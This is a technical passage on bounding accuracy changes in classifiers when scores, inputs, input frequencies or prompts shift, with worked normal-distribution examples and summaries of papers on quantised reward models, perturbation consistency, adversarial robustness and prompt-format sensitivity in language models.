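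The bound on excess error fails for a trained model whose scores are only weakly related to η. Suppose 10% of messages have small positive scores and η = 0.95 for all of them. A slight change in the scores could flip all their predicted labels, and accuracy would fall by 9 points. If the small scores had been negative, the same flips would have raised accuracy by 9 points. A bound on the score margin alone limits the fraction of labels that flip, and accuracy can change by at most that fraction.

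### More than two labels

A network with many classes predicts the class with the highest logit. Suppose that class a has the highest logit z_a, and that the logits then change by amounts Δ. Another class b can overtake a only if

z_a − z_b ≤ Δ_b − Δ_a.

The left side is at least the gap between the top two logits, and the right side is at most |Δ_a| + |Δ_b|. The predicted label can therefore change only if that gap is no larger than the combined change in the two competing logits. For example, if class a has a logit of 4 and its nearest rival has 3.5, lowering the first by 0.1 and raising the second by 0.3 does not change the prediction, because the combined change of 0.4 is smaller than the gap of 0.5.

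If no logit changes by more than d, the predicted label cannot flip when the gap between the top two logits is above 2d. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Accurate Is Accurate Enough?* that this rule holds for errors in numerical approximations, and note that it works with either the exact or the approximate gap. Under a margin bound on the gap, the flip rate is at most C·(2d)^α. This bound can be loose because only differences between logits affect the prediction. For example, adding the same number to every logit changes no prediction, however large the number.

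Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, state the rule in terms of the whole vector of changes. They write ‖Δ‖ for its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and prove that a flip requires

top-two gap ≤ |Δ_a| + max over b ≠ a of |Δ_b| ≤ √2·‖Δ‖.

The factor √2 cannot be smaller. If the leading logit falls by s, another rises by s, and the rest don't change, the gap between those two shrinks by 2s, which equals √2·‖Δ‖.

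### Perturbation consistency and confidence

Kalita and Singh used this result to study a popular check on image classifiers, in which a prediction counts as reliable if it stays the same when the image is altered slightly. They altered each image in six mild ways: a 2-degree rotation, small changes in brightness and contrast, added noise, blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combined the share of alterations that kept the label with the stability of the model's confidence. They ran 201 evaluations on four datasets (two of everyday objects, one of scenes and one of retinal scans), with three random seeds per configuration.

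Kalita and Singh compared the consistency score with the probability that the model assigns to its top class, which needs no altered images. They measured how well each score separated correct from incorrect predictions by AUROC, the probability that a random correct prediction scores higher than a random incorrect one (0.5 is chance). For convolutional networks with frozen features, the consistency score reached 0.819 and the top-class probability 0.876, although the consistency score took 8 to 15 times as much computation. The consistency score also did worse on average in every other family of models.

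Under the flip rule, whether an alteration flips a prediction depends on how far the logits move and on the gap, which is already known from the unaltered output. Consistency can therefore add information about errors beyond the gap only if the logits move differently for correct and incorrect predictions with the same gap. Kalita and Singh tested this by sorting the images of each run into ten groups by gap. Within these groups, the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance. In the convolutional networks, the size of the movement was also almost uncorrelated with the gap over all images, which is close to the independence that makes average closeness sufficient.

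Kalita and Singh also used the rule to certify that a new image's predicted label will not change. For each of 1,000 calibration images, they computed √2·‖Δ‖ for the alteration that moved the logits most. They then used these values to set a threshold that a new image's value exceeds with probability at most 5%, and certified every new image whose gap was above the threshold. A certified image's label can change only if the image's own value exceeds the threshold, so the probability that an image is certified and its label changes is at most 5%. The proof requires calibration and new images to be exchangeable, which a distribution shift can violate.

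In 84 runs, the largest observed probability was 0.3%, but the certificate applied to only 23% of images on average. It covered 64% of the images in one set of everyday objects when the classifiers were transformers, whose gaps were large compared with the movement of their logits. On CIFAR-10 with convolutional networks, it covered 1.2%.

The exceptions were cases where the gap itself was misleading. On images with heavy noise, consistency detected errors better than the gap did, by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC, probably because blurring removes some of the noise that caused the wrong answer. This gain largely disappeared without labelled examples of similar noise. Deliberate attacks also made the gap misleading. They made the wrong class look very likely, so at the smallest attack size the top-class probability distinguished clean from attacked images with an AUROC of only 0.37, compared with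 0.83 for consistency. An attacker who knew about the consistency check could evade it, but few such attacks still changed the prediction.

A low flip rate is also compatible with poor accuracy. On the retinal scans, the frozen convolutional networks kept 91% to 93% of their predictions under the alterations but were right only 62% to 65% of the time. (The rotation left these small images unchanged, which made the predictions look somewhat more stable.)

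### Language models at lower precision

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, to save memory. This changes the scores but not the inputs, as in the argument above. *The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) measured the effect on reward models, which score the responses of language models. A reward model prefers the response with the higher score, so the difference between two responses' scores serves as f. The main test used 2,985 pairs of responses from a benchmark that specifies the better response in each pair.

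Depending on the model and the quantisation method, between 1.1% and 12.3% of preferences flipped. In one model with a billion parameters, 60 preferences flipped from correct to wrong and 59 from wrong to correct, so accuracy moved only from 88.41% to 88.38%. But in a smaller model under another 4-bit format, 265 flipped from correct to wrong and only 101 from wrong to correct, so accuracy fell by 5.5 points. Quantisation flipped 27% of that model's wrong preferences and only 10% of its correct ones, but the model started with seven times as many correct ones.

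Shewale and colleagues compared each margin with σ, the standard deviation of the changes in score differences caused by quantisation. Across 30 combinations of reward model and method, 89% to 100% of flips had an original margin below 2σ. The flip argument implies only that each flipped margin was no larger than its own change. Flips could therefore have occurred at larger margins if quantisation had changed a few scores enormously, but in these models it mostly did not.

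The share of preferences with margins below 2σ also helps explain why smaller models had higher flip rates. In one model family under one method, the share fell from 24.9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0% at 8 billion, while the flip rate fell from 6.8% to 1.2%.

If the changes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and are independent of the margin m, a preference flips with probability Φ(−|m|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 16% at a margin of σ and 2% at 2σ. In all 30 cases, the formula overestimated the overall flip rate. However, it failed for some language models that judge responses by writing a verdict. For one of them, it predicted a flip rate of 23.6%, but the observed rate was 37.6% because many flips occurred at margins of 3σ to 5σ.

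Most flips also occurred near the boundary in other measurements. In a preregistered test, *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found that 86% to 100% of flips occurred on the 16.3% of questions where the original model's top probability was below 0.7. However, one 4-bit version flipped 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original was at least 90% confident. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) found that about half of the choices with a margin below 0.1 flipped, as expected if quantization is equally likely to push a near tie either way.

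**Worst cases and typical cases.** Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models with the originals. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a flip here is a change in the most probable one. Felicio measured the change by TV, the average total variation between the old and new probabilities, and proved that

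flip rate ≤ F(h) + 2·TV/h for every h > 0,

where F(h) is the share of positions at which the top two probabilities differ by less than h. This is the split argument for p = 1. If F(h) is at most proportional to h, the best choice of h gives a bound proportional to √TV.

The observed flip rates were far below the bound, with a median of 16% of it, and grew in proportion to TV instead of its square root. Felicio's explanation is close to the independence argument. When the top two tokens were nearly tied, compression narrowed the gap between them about as often as it widened it, so the flip rate was roughly half the density of gaps at zero times the average size of the change in the gap. For each kind of text, the measured flip rate was between 0.93 and 1.09 times this prediction. I would therefore treat the square-root bound as a limit on flips even when changes are badly placed, not as a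 forecast for ordinary compression.

The argument for fixed inputs applies to generated text only up to the first changed token, because every later token depends on the earlier ones. If each token flips with probability 0.3%, a 200-token answer can have up to a 60% chance of containing a flip. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models in two 16-bit number formats, always choosing the most probable token. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text, depending on the model and task.

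Du and colleagues examined 59 prompts whose outputs diverged in one small model. The median gap between the top two logits at the measured step was about 0.00001, against about 5.9 for matched prompts whose outputs agreed. The gap was exactly zero in 30 of the 59 cases, so a margin bound that excluded ties would not have covered those 30. More precise arithmetic greatly reduces this divergence. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that over 90% of one model's answers to a set of mathematics problems varied between computing configurations in a 16-bit format, against 2.2% in a 32-bit format.

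A different text may still contain the right answer. In another model, Du and colleagues found that the final answers to 19% of mathematics prompts changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse. The flip rate per token does not limit the change in accuracy per answer, since one changed token can alter the whole solution. In an extreme example from Felicio, two ways of removing weights from the same model changed nearly the same share of tokens, but one reduced accuracy on mathematics problems by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

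The flip rate also depends on which inputs the model receives. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) studied a compressed model that chooses between options, and measured margins as differences in log-probability. Only 4% of items from the model's own family of tasks had a margin below 1, compared with 59% of items from public test sets. This accounted for much of the higher flip rate on the public sets, so a bound based on margins from familiar data can badly underestimate the number of flips on other data.

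## Accuracy when the inputs themselves move

Blur, background noise, rewording and sensor drift change an input but not its label. Pairing each original input X with its altered version X′ gives a label-preserving coupling of the source P and the target Q. The model stays the same, so its accuracy can change only where f(X′) and f(X) have different signs.

### A limit on how far every input moves

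Suppose that f is L-Lipschitz and that no input moves by more than r. Then no score changes by more than L·r, so by the earlier flip argument only inputs with |f(X)| ≤ L·r can change their predicted label. Hence

|accuracy on Q − accuracy on P| ≤ P(|f(X)| ≤ L·r) ≤ C·(L·r)^α.

The second step uses the margin bound on the model's scores, and only the source distribution has to satisfy that bound. An engineer who knows L and r can therefore compute the bound before seeing any altered data.

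The Lipschitz constant L is often large or unknown for a deep network. If the distances to the decision boundary are available, they give a bound that doesn't need L. An input that moves by at most r can change its predicted label only if it starts within r of the boundary, so the probability of a change is at most P(distance ≤ r). This bound is never worse than the one that uses L, because every input within r of the boundary has a score margin of at most L·r.

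For example, let X be standard normal and f(x) = x. Then L = 1, and the margin bound holds with α = 1 and C = 0.80. If every input moves by at most 0.1, no more than 8.0% of predictions can flip, because P(|X| ≤ 0.1) = 0.080. A drift that adds 0.1 to every input flips the predictions only for inputs between −0.1 and 0, which are 4.0% of the total.

A few inputs may move much farther than the rest, for instance when mud covers a camera lens. If all but a fraction q of inputs move by at most r, the bound becomes C·(L·r)^α + q, because at worst the predictions for all the exceptions flip.

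### A limit on the average movement

Often the only available limit is on the average movement w = E‖X′ − X‖. The average change in score is then at most L·w, so the earlier bound from Markov's inequality, for scores that are close only on average, gives for every t > 0

|accuracy on Q − accuracy on P| ≤ C·t^α + L·w/t.

At the best t, the bound is of order w^(α/(1+α)). For α = 1 it equals 2·√(C·L·w).

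In the normal example, an average movement of 0.01 gives an upper bound of 2·√(0.80 × 0.01), or about 18%, on the share of predictions that flip. If no input moved by more than 0.01, at most 0.8% could flip. The first bound is much larger because an average of 0.01 allows 10% of inputs to move by 0.1 each while the rest stay still. If the inputs that move are those nearest zero, even a small average movement can flip many predictions.

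The true worst case is 12.6%, somewhat less than 18%. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) gives a general formula for the highest probability that an event can reach when the average movement is limited. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, apply it to classification errors. Let d(X) be the distance that an input has to move before the model misclassifies it, with d(X) = 0 if the model is already wrong. Then for every t > 0,

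error on Q ≤ w/t + E[max(0, 1 − d(X)/t)].

If the model gets an input wrong after the move, that input has moved by at least d(X), so its movement divided by t, plus 1 − d(X)/t, is at least 1. Averaging over inputs gives the inequality. The difficult part of the theorem is proving that, under mild conditions, the best t gives the worst case exactly.

The formula is tighter than the argument with Markov's inequality because an input at distance t/2 counts as half an input, not a whole one. If at most C·t^α of inputs are correct and within t of misclassification, the increase in error is at most

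C·((1 + α)·w/(αC))^(α/(1+α)),

which for α = 1 is √(2Cw) instead of 2√(Cw). The order in w stays the same.

The worst case moves the inputs nearest the decision boundary first. If the label in the normal example is the sign of x, every flipped prediction is an error. The most damaging change with an average movement of 0.01 pushes all inputs within 0.159 of zero just across it. These inputs make up 12.6% of the total and move by 0.079 on average, so the average movement over all inputs is 0.126 × 0.079 ≈ 0.01.

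| Size of the limit | Worst case if it applies to every input | Worst case if it applies to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.08% | 4.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 12.6% |
| 0.1 | 8.0% | 39.5% |

To reduce the worst case tenfold, the limit on how far each input can move must be 10 times smaller, or the limit on the average movement 100 times smaller. Having both limits helps. With an average of 0.01 and a maximum of 0.1, at most 8.0% of predictions can flip. If the size of each movement is also independent of the input, an average movement of 0.01 can flip at most 0.8%. Weather and lens blur are not aimed at inputs near a model's boundary, so the figures in the last column are probably far too pessimistic for them.

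Ho-Nguyen and Wright use a greedy procedure to find the worst-case error on a finite test set. Suppose a model misclassifies 50 of 1,000 photographs and the average movement is at most 0.01, so the total movement is at most 10. The procedure sorts the other 950 photographs by their distance from misclassification and adds up the distances, smallest first, until the total reaches 10. If that takes 60 photographs, 110 are misclassified in the worst case, an error of 11%.

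Ho-Nguyen and Wright also show that when w is very small, the worst-case error increases by w/γ, where γ is the smallest distance to the boundary among correctly classified examples. This resembles the case α = ∞, where no inputs lie close to the boundary. The resemblance is partly an artefact of sampling, because any finite test set has such a gap even if the underlying distribution has none. With n equally weighted examples, the formula holds only for w up to γ/n, so its range shrinks as the test set grows.

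A single average may also be too crude if inputs can change in several ways, such as in brightness and sharpness. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) extends the duality theorem to several movement budgets at once.

### When the labels follow the new inputs

Suppose a clinic predicts heart disease from blood pressure. A faulty cuff that adds 5 units to every reading is a label-preserving change, because it does not change which patients have heart disease. If the clinic instead begins to see patients whose pressure really is 5 units higher, the readings may have the same distribution as with the faulty cuff, but more of the patients will be ill. This is a covariate shift, in which η stays the same and determines the label probabilities at the new inputs.

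To bound the change in accuracy, take any coupling of the source inputs X with the target inputs X′. At an input x, a classifier h is right with probability η(x) if it predicts 1 and 1 − η(x) if it predicts 0. If h gives the same prediction for X and X′, these probabilities differ by |η(X) − η(X′)|. If the predictions differ, the probabilities can differ by at most 1. Averaging over pairs gives

|accuracy on Q − accuracy on P| ≤ P(h(X) ≠ h(X′)) + E|η(X) − η(X′)|.

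The margin bound on scores controls the first term as before. Bounding the second term requires η to change slowly. If η changes by at most M per unit of distance, the second term is at most M·w.

The Bayes classifier does not need the flip term. It is right at x with probability max(η(x), 1 − η(x)), and this maximum changes by no more than η does, even when η crosses 1/2 and the prediction flips. Hence

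|Bayes accuracy on Q − Bayes accuracy on P| ≤ E|η(X) − η(X′)| ≤ M·w.

This bound needs no margin condition, and it is proportional to the average movement rather than its square root. Therefore, if η changes slowly and small movements still cause a large loss of accuracy, that loss must come from the classifier's excess error.

The flip term is still necessary for other classifiers. Let η be 0.9 for every input, X standard normal, and h the rule that predicts 1 when x ≥ 0. The second term is zero, but adding 0.1 to every input changes 4.0% of predictions from 0 to 1. Each change raises the probability that the prediction is correct from 0.1 to 0.9, so accuracy rises by 3.2 points.

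The faulty cuff and the new patients can change accuracy in opposite directions, even for the Bayes classifier. Let X again be standard normal, and let η(x) = Φ(x), the standard normal CDF, so that h is the Bayes classifier and has an accuracy of 75%. If a faulty instrument adds 0.1 to every reading, h flips 4.0% of its predictions, but accuracy falls by only 0.16 points because both labels are almost equally likely for the flipped inputs. If the population itself shifts by 0.1, accuracy rises by 0.08 points because slightly more inputs lie where the label is clear. The bound on the change for the Bayes classifier is 2.8 points, since it cannot account for increases and decreases that cancel.

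Covariate shift can also mean that some inputs become more common, as parcel notices do in December. Couplings work poorly in this case because they may have to pair very different messages.

### Adversarial changes as the worst case

An adversary who knows the model and the correct label may change each input differently. The robust error is the probability that some change of size at most r leads to a wrong prediction. A label-preserving shift that moves every input by at most r cannot produce a higher error, because the adversary could have made the same changes.

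Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the probability that an input is correctly classified but lies within r of the decision boundary. It is at most the total mass within r of the boundary, which gives

robust error − ordinary error ≤ P(distance ≤ r) ≤ P(|f(X)| ≤ L·r) ≤ C·(L·r)^α.

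The paper presents this boundary mass as a formal justification for the existence of adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that cause errors. However, the split follows directly from the definitions. It shows where the additional errors occur but does not explain why training places the boundary so close to the data.

Zhang and colleagues proposed TRADES, which adds a penalty during training for large differences between a model's scores on an input and on nearby inputs. They reported an accuracy of about 57% under attacks that had reduced earlier defences to about 47%. The penalty lowers ordinary accuracy, and they construct an example where ordinary and robust accuracy conflict to an extreme degree. Inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and η alternates between 0 and 1 on stretches of length r. The Bayes classifier has an ordinary error of 0 and a robust error of 100%,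 because every input lies within r of a stretch with the other label. A classifier that always predicts 1 has an ordinary error and a robust error of 50%.

The example also satisfies the strictest version of the Tsybakov condition, because the noise margin is 1/2 everywhere and so α = ∞. Small movements can still make every prediction wrong, so a large margin exponent guarantees nothing about moving inputs unless η also changes slowly in space. If η changes by at most M per unit of distance, every input within r of the Bayes boundary has a noise margin of at most M·r. The version of the condition that counts ties then bounds the Bayes classifier's boundary error by C·(M·r)^α. As shown earlier, the exponent for such an η usually cannot exceed 1, so the bound shrinks no faster than r wherever η crosses 1/2 among plentiful data.

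Later papers kept the split but did not always define its parts the same way. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) defines the boundary error as the probability that some small change alters the prediction, whether or not the prediction was correct. This counts misclassified inputs near the boundary twice, so the sum is only an upper bound on the robust error. The paper also reports that fairness constraints may reduce the distance between inputs and the boundary, which could make a model easier to attack without lowering its ordinary accuracy. *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) replaces the radius r with a score margin of L·r, as in the bound above, because scores are easier to work with than distances.

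For neural networks, L depends on the weights. The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and in common architectures the product of these norms is an upper limit on L. Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, study classifiers that vote over many random changes to the input and the weights. They prove an upper bound on the error on new data that holds under every change within a certain radius. Both the bound and the radius depend on the spectral norms, so their training method penalises large norms. Smaller norms do not automatically help, because halving every score halves both L and the score margins, and the same input changes still flip the prediction.

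### Many small changes can add up

Let X have 10,000 independent standard normal coordinates, which could stand for the readings of 10,000 sensors. Let the score f(x) be the sum of the coordinates divided by 100. The weight vector then has length 1, so f(X) is standard normal, as in the one-dimensional example.

If every coordinate changes by 0.01 in the same direction, the sum changes by 100 and the score by 1. An adversary can therefore flip the predictions for the 68% of inputs with |f(X)| ≤ 1, compared with 0.8% for a change of the same Euclidean length to a single coordinate.

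The two examples have the same score distribution but different distance margins. For a linear classifier, Ho-Nguyen and Wright give the distance to the boundary as the absolute value of the score divided by a norm of the weights. When distance means the largest change in any coordinate, this norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 100 here, so an input with a score of 1 is 0.01 from the boundary. The change that moves it to the boundary has Euclidean length 1, while a typical input has length 100.

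How many predictions actually flip depends on whether the small changes point the same way:

| Change to each of the 10,000 coordinates | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|
| 0.01 in the most damaging direction for each input | 68% |
| 0.01 added to every coordinate | 34% |
| 0.01 added or subtracted independently at random | 0.3% |

In the last row, the changes mostly cancel, and the score moves by only about 0.01. Shared drift is much more damaging than independent noise of the same size, even without an adversary. A limit on the change in each coordinate or on the total length of the change does not distinguish between them.

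One can also measure the effect of noise directly. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) repeatedly add normally distributed noise to a network's test inputs and estimate a level that its mean squared error stays below in 95% of repetitions. This works without access to the weights, and they prefer it partly because Lipschitz methods can restrict what a network can express and take a lot of computation. However, the test covers only the noise it samples. In the sensor example, a tester who used independent noise would see almost no harm from a change of 0.01 and would miss the effect of drift.

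### Language models and harmless changes to prompts

*Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) studies changes to prompts that should not matter to a human reader. Format changes altered the template around a question, for example by turning "Option 1:" into "Option i." Text changes added typing errors, markup or invisible characters. Neither kind was chosen to attack the model. The correct answers stayed the same, so pairing each original prompt with its changed version gives a label-preserving coupling.

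The experiments used three open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B and Olmo-3-7B, on classification tasks where the first generated token determines the answer. Each task had 200 sampled examples, each altered in 200 ways. The metric was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class.

Format changes lowered balanced accuracy by 2.3 to 55.0 points, depending on the model and task. Llama had the largest drop, on multiple-choice questions that require combining two facts. On the same questions, Qwen lost 35.6 points under format changes but gained 0.5 under text changes. So we can infer little about a model's sensitivity to one harmless change from its sensitivity to another.

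These tasks are not representative, because Zhou and colleagues kept only those where a model did well on the original prompts and lost more than 1 point when the prompts changed. On a longer list of 24 tasks for Llama, which includes tasks that failed this filter, the median loss under format changes was about 2.6 points, and accuracy rose on eight tasks.

A bound of the form C·(L·r)^α is hard to apply to prompts, since an invisible character is a tiny edit to a reader but may move a model's internal features a long way. Zhou and colleagues therefore analyse how those features move. For each prompt, they define the margin ρ as the distance in the last layer's features to the nearest boundary between the correct answer and another answer, with a negative sign when the model is wrong. A random change to the prompt adds a random shift to ρ, with mean μ and variance ν.

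The altered prompt gets the right answer when ρ plus the shift is positive. If ρ + μ > 0, Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of failure to ν/(ρ + μ)². This bound guarantees a failure rate of at most 10% when the average margin after the change, ρ + μ, is at least 3.2 standard deviations above zero. Zhou and colleagues call a prompt certified when it passes a test of this kind, and they also try a stricter test based on the range of the shift.

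The mean μ matters because harmless changes may not cancel out. If they push the features in a consistent direction, a prompt with a comfortable margin can fail most of the time even if the variance is small. The paper reports such shifts in many of Llama's features and describes them as a major cause of the lost accuracy.

One of their theoretical results never improves on an elementary bound. It concerns a γ-Lipschitz score whose n inputs each change independently by at most c, and it limits the change in score, with high probability, to the largest mean shift plus a term of at least 1.17·γ·c·√n. But the Lipschitz property alone implies that the change is always at most γ·c·√n. A second version, which uses the variance instead, does not have this problem.

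The table shows averages over the selected tasks. The loss is relative to accuracy on the original prompts, and the certificates use Chebyshev's inequality with a failure rate of 10%.

| Model and change | Accuracy lost | Prompts certified | Certified after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, format | 26.2% | 7.9% | 17.4% |
| Olmo, format | 16.7% | 8.9% | 36.4% |
| Qwen, format | 17.9% | 9.4% | 55.7% |
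| Llama, text | 21.3% | 20.7% | 29.5% |
| Olmo, text | 26.9% | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen, text | 2.8% | 32.4% | 63.8% |

Before any correction, the models reached a balanced accuracy of at least 98.4% on altered versions of certified prompts in every task, well above the 90% that the certificates guaranteed. When the prompt format changed in a task about the consistency of short stories, Llama reached 99.7% on certified prompts and 58.9% on the others.

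But few prompts qualified, and in 15 of the 35 combinations of model, task and type of change, none did. A model could still be robust without certified prompts. Qwen had none when choosing titles for stories under format changes, yet its balanced accuracy on the altered prompts was 92.0%. The guarantees for new prompts from the same task were weaker still. The highest average was 19.0%, for Qwen under text changes, although its measured accuracy on the three tasks was between 76% and 95%. These guarantees also subtract an allowance for sampling error, which is large because the authors reserved only 15% of the 200 examples for this purpose.

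The last column of the table shows the effect of correcting the systematic shift. Zhou and colleagues used linear regression to predict how much a change to the prompt moves each logit, then subtracted the prediction, which requires no labels. In five of the six rows, the correction recovered on average between half and nearly all of the lost accuracy. For Llama under format changes, it recovered only 20% on average, and the results varied enormously between tasks. The correction also lowered accuracy on the original prompts by 1% to 16% on average, so it is worthwhile only if altered prompts are common.

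Earlier research found that random changes do little harm to networks with high-dimensional features, much as independent noise flips only 0.3% of predictions in the sensor example. Zhou and colleagues attribute their different result to the low effective dimension of their tasks, whose features vary mainly along four or five directions. With so few directions, random changes cancel out less.

The study does not estimate a margin exponent, so it does not test whether the boundary mass follows C·t^α. Its detailed results cover only single-token answers. In a smaller test of longer answers, changing the text lowered Qwen's rate of exact matches by 34.3 points on grade-school mathematics problems and by 35.9 points on trivia questions, much more than on the classification tasks.

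## Accuracy when input frequencies or labels change

Blur and rewording alter the inputs. Other shifts leave each input unchanged but alter how common some inputs are or how probable their labels are. A fixed classifier then gives each input the same prediction, so its flip rate is zero, but its accuracy can still change a lot.

### Covariate shift with a bounded density ratio

Under covariate shift, the source and the target share the same η and therefore the same Bayes classifier. Suppose that the density ratio dQ/dP is at most B, so that no input is more than B times as common in the target as in the source. Then Q(A) ≤ B·P(A) for every event A. Applying this to the event that the noise margin is small gives

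Q(0 < |η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ B·C·t^α.

The target thus satisfies the Tsybakov condition with the same exponent as the source and with constant B·C. The target also gives the inputs where a classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier at most B times the weight that the source gives them, so

excess error on Q ≤ B · (excess error on P).

This second inequality holds without a margin condition. When parcel notices go from 20% to 50% of messages, B is 2.5, and the excess error of the filter that passes them all rises from 4 to 10 points, a factor of exactly 2.5.

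By the same reasoning, a classifier's total error after the shift is at most B times its source error. For this filter, that bound allows the error to rise 24 points, from 16% to 40%. The total variation distance is 0.3, which allows a rise of 30 points. The actual rise is 16.5 points. The ratio gives a much tighter bound when the source error is small, because it multiplies that error instead of adding a fixed amount, as total variation does.

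Kpotufe and Martinet describe the bounded ratio as arguably the most studied case of covariate shift, and *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) calls the ratio a central quantity in the field. But a bound is a strong assumption. If inputs follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and the mean shifts from 0 to 1, the ratio is e^(x − 1/2), which has no upper limit.

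### When the ratio has no upper limit

A weaker assumption allows a few very large ratios. Let w = dQ/dP, and suppose that for some q > 1 the quantity

M = (E_P[w^q])^(1/q)

is finite, where E_P is an average over the source. Hölder's inequality limits the average of a product by a product of two such moments. Applied to w and the indicator of an event A, it gives

Q(A) = E_P[w·1{A}] ≤ M·P(A)^(1 − 1/q).

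The boundary mass of the target is therefore at most

M·C^(1 − 1/q)·t^(α(1 − 1/q)).

The guaranteed exponent falls from α to α(1 − 1/q), which is half of α when q = 2 and approaches α as q grows. The target excess error is at most M times the source excess error raised to the power 1 − 1/q. With q = 2 and M = 2, if the source excess error is 1%, the bound allows a target excess error of up to 20%.

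*Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) considers predicting numbers instead of labels and makes the assumption with q = 2, that the average of w² is at most V². It trains on n source examples weighted by their ratios, capping each weight at √(nV²). The cap keeps a few rare examples from dominating the fit.

For the normal distribution whose mean drifts by 1, M is e^((q−1)/2), which is finite for every q. Increasing q therefore brings the exponent arbitrarily close to α, but also makes the constant larger. For an event with source probability 0.8%, the bound with the best q gives a target probability of at most 11%. The true maximum is 7.9%, which occurs when the event is that x lies in the upper tail.

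The loss of exponent can be real and not just a weakness of the proof. Let the source be the earlier example with α = 3, in which η(x) = 1/2 + x/2 and the density on the interval from −1 to 1 is proportional to x², and let the target be uniform on the same interval. The noise margin is at most t with probability (2t)³ in the source and 2t in the target:

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Margin exponent α | 3 | 1 |
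| Constant C | 8 | 2 |
| Mass with noise margin at most 0.1 | 0.8% | 20% |
| Bayes accuracy | 87.5% | 75% |

The ratio is 1/(3x²), and its q-th moment is finite only for q below 3/2. Hölder's inequality then guarantees every exponent below 3·(1 − 2/3) = 1, and the true exponent is 1. The bound on the mass itself is looser, and with q = 4/3 it allows up to 52% of target inputs to have a noise margin of at most 0.1.

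No fixed multiple relates the two excess errors in this example. A classifier that gives the wrong label only when |x| ≤ s has an excess error of 3s⁴/4 in the source and s²/2 in the target. For s = 0.2, these are 0.12% and 2%, a ratio of 17. For s = 0.02, the ratio is about 1,700. When a source has few inputs near the boundary, mistakes there add little to its excess error, and its margin exponent is high for the same reason.

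Kpotufe and Martinet avoid the problem by imposing the Tsybakov condition directly on the target. This is a natural choice for a theorem, but the condition is hard to check in practice. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) does not use the condition, partly because it often fails and partly because it is hard to verify without target labels.

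### What the condition implies for Bayes accuracy

Even the Bayes classifier lost 12.5 points in the example above. Since Bayes accuracy is 1/2 plus the average noise margin, a limit on small noise margins should prevent it from falling too low. To derive the limit, assume that ties have probability zero, so that P(|η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^α. The average of a nonnegative quantity is the integral over t of the probability that it exceeds t. Write s = C^(−1/α) for the value at which the bound C·t^α reaches 1. Then

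E|η(X) − 1/2| ≥ ∫₀^s (1 − C·t^α) dt = s − s/(1 + α),

and therefore

Bayes accuracy ≥ 1/2 + (α/(1 + α))·C^(−1/α).

The assumption about ties matters because the version of the condition that ignores them holds with any exponent even when every label is a fair coin toss and Bayes accuracy is therefore 50%.

Every distribution with uniform inputs and η(x) = 1/2 + sign(x)·|x|^k/2 meets the bound exactly, so the bound cannot be improved for this family. Bayes accuracy is 62.5% for k = 3, 75% for k = 1 and 83.3% for k = 1/2. The bound is loose for the scam filter's messages. It guarantees 72% with α = 1 and C = 2.3, and only 63% with α = 3 and C = 200, while the actual accuracy is 88%. The larger exponent gives the weaker guarantee here because its constant is so much larger.

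A source and target that satisfy the same margin condition need not have the same Bayes accuracy, because the condition sets no upper limit below 100%. With C = 2 and α = 1, Bayes accuracy can be anywhere from 75% to 100%, and a covariate shift can produce the full 25-point difference. Let η(x) = 1/2 + x/2 again, and suppose that all source inputs lie at −1 or 1, where the labels are certain, while the target inputs are uniform. Both distributions satisfy the condition with these constants, but Bayes accuracy falls from 100% on the source to 75% on the target.

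Combined with a density ratio of at most B, the source condition does give a floor for the target:

Bayes accuracy on Q ≥ 1/2 + (α/(1 + α))·(B·C)^(−1/α).

The uniform source with a straight-line η has a Bayes error of 25%. With B = 3, multiplying that error by 3 gives a useless bound of 75% on the target's Bayes error. The floor on the target's Bayes accuracy is 58.3%, and a target that is uniform on the interval from −1/3 to 1/3, where the ratio is exactly 3, attains it. When the source error is small, multiplying gives the better bound, so a Bayes error of 2% can grow to at most 6%.

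### Confident errors

A trained classifier can do much worse than the Bayes classifier even when no input is near a boundary. Suppose the text of every message determines its label, so η is always 0 or 1. A filter gives each message a score of −6 or 6 and labels everything correctly except fake job offers, which are always scams but pass with a score of −6. They differ so much from the messages the filter flags that changing the prediction would take many edits.

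Fake job offers make up 1% of the source distribution and 50% of the target distribution, and the filter's accuracy falls from 99% to 50%. Every message has a noise margin of 1/2 and a score margin of 6 on both distributions, and all the distance margins are large. Every version of the margin condition therefore holds with α = ∞ before and after the shift.

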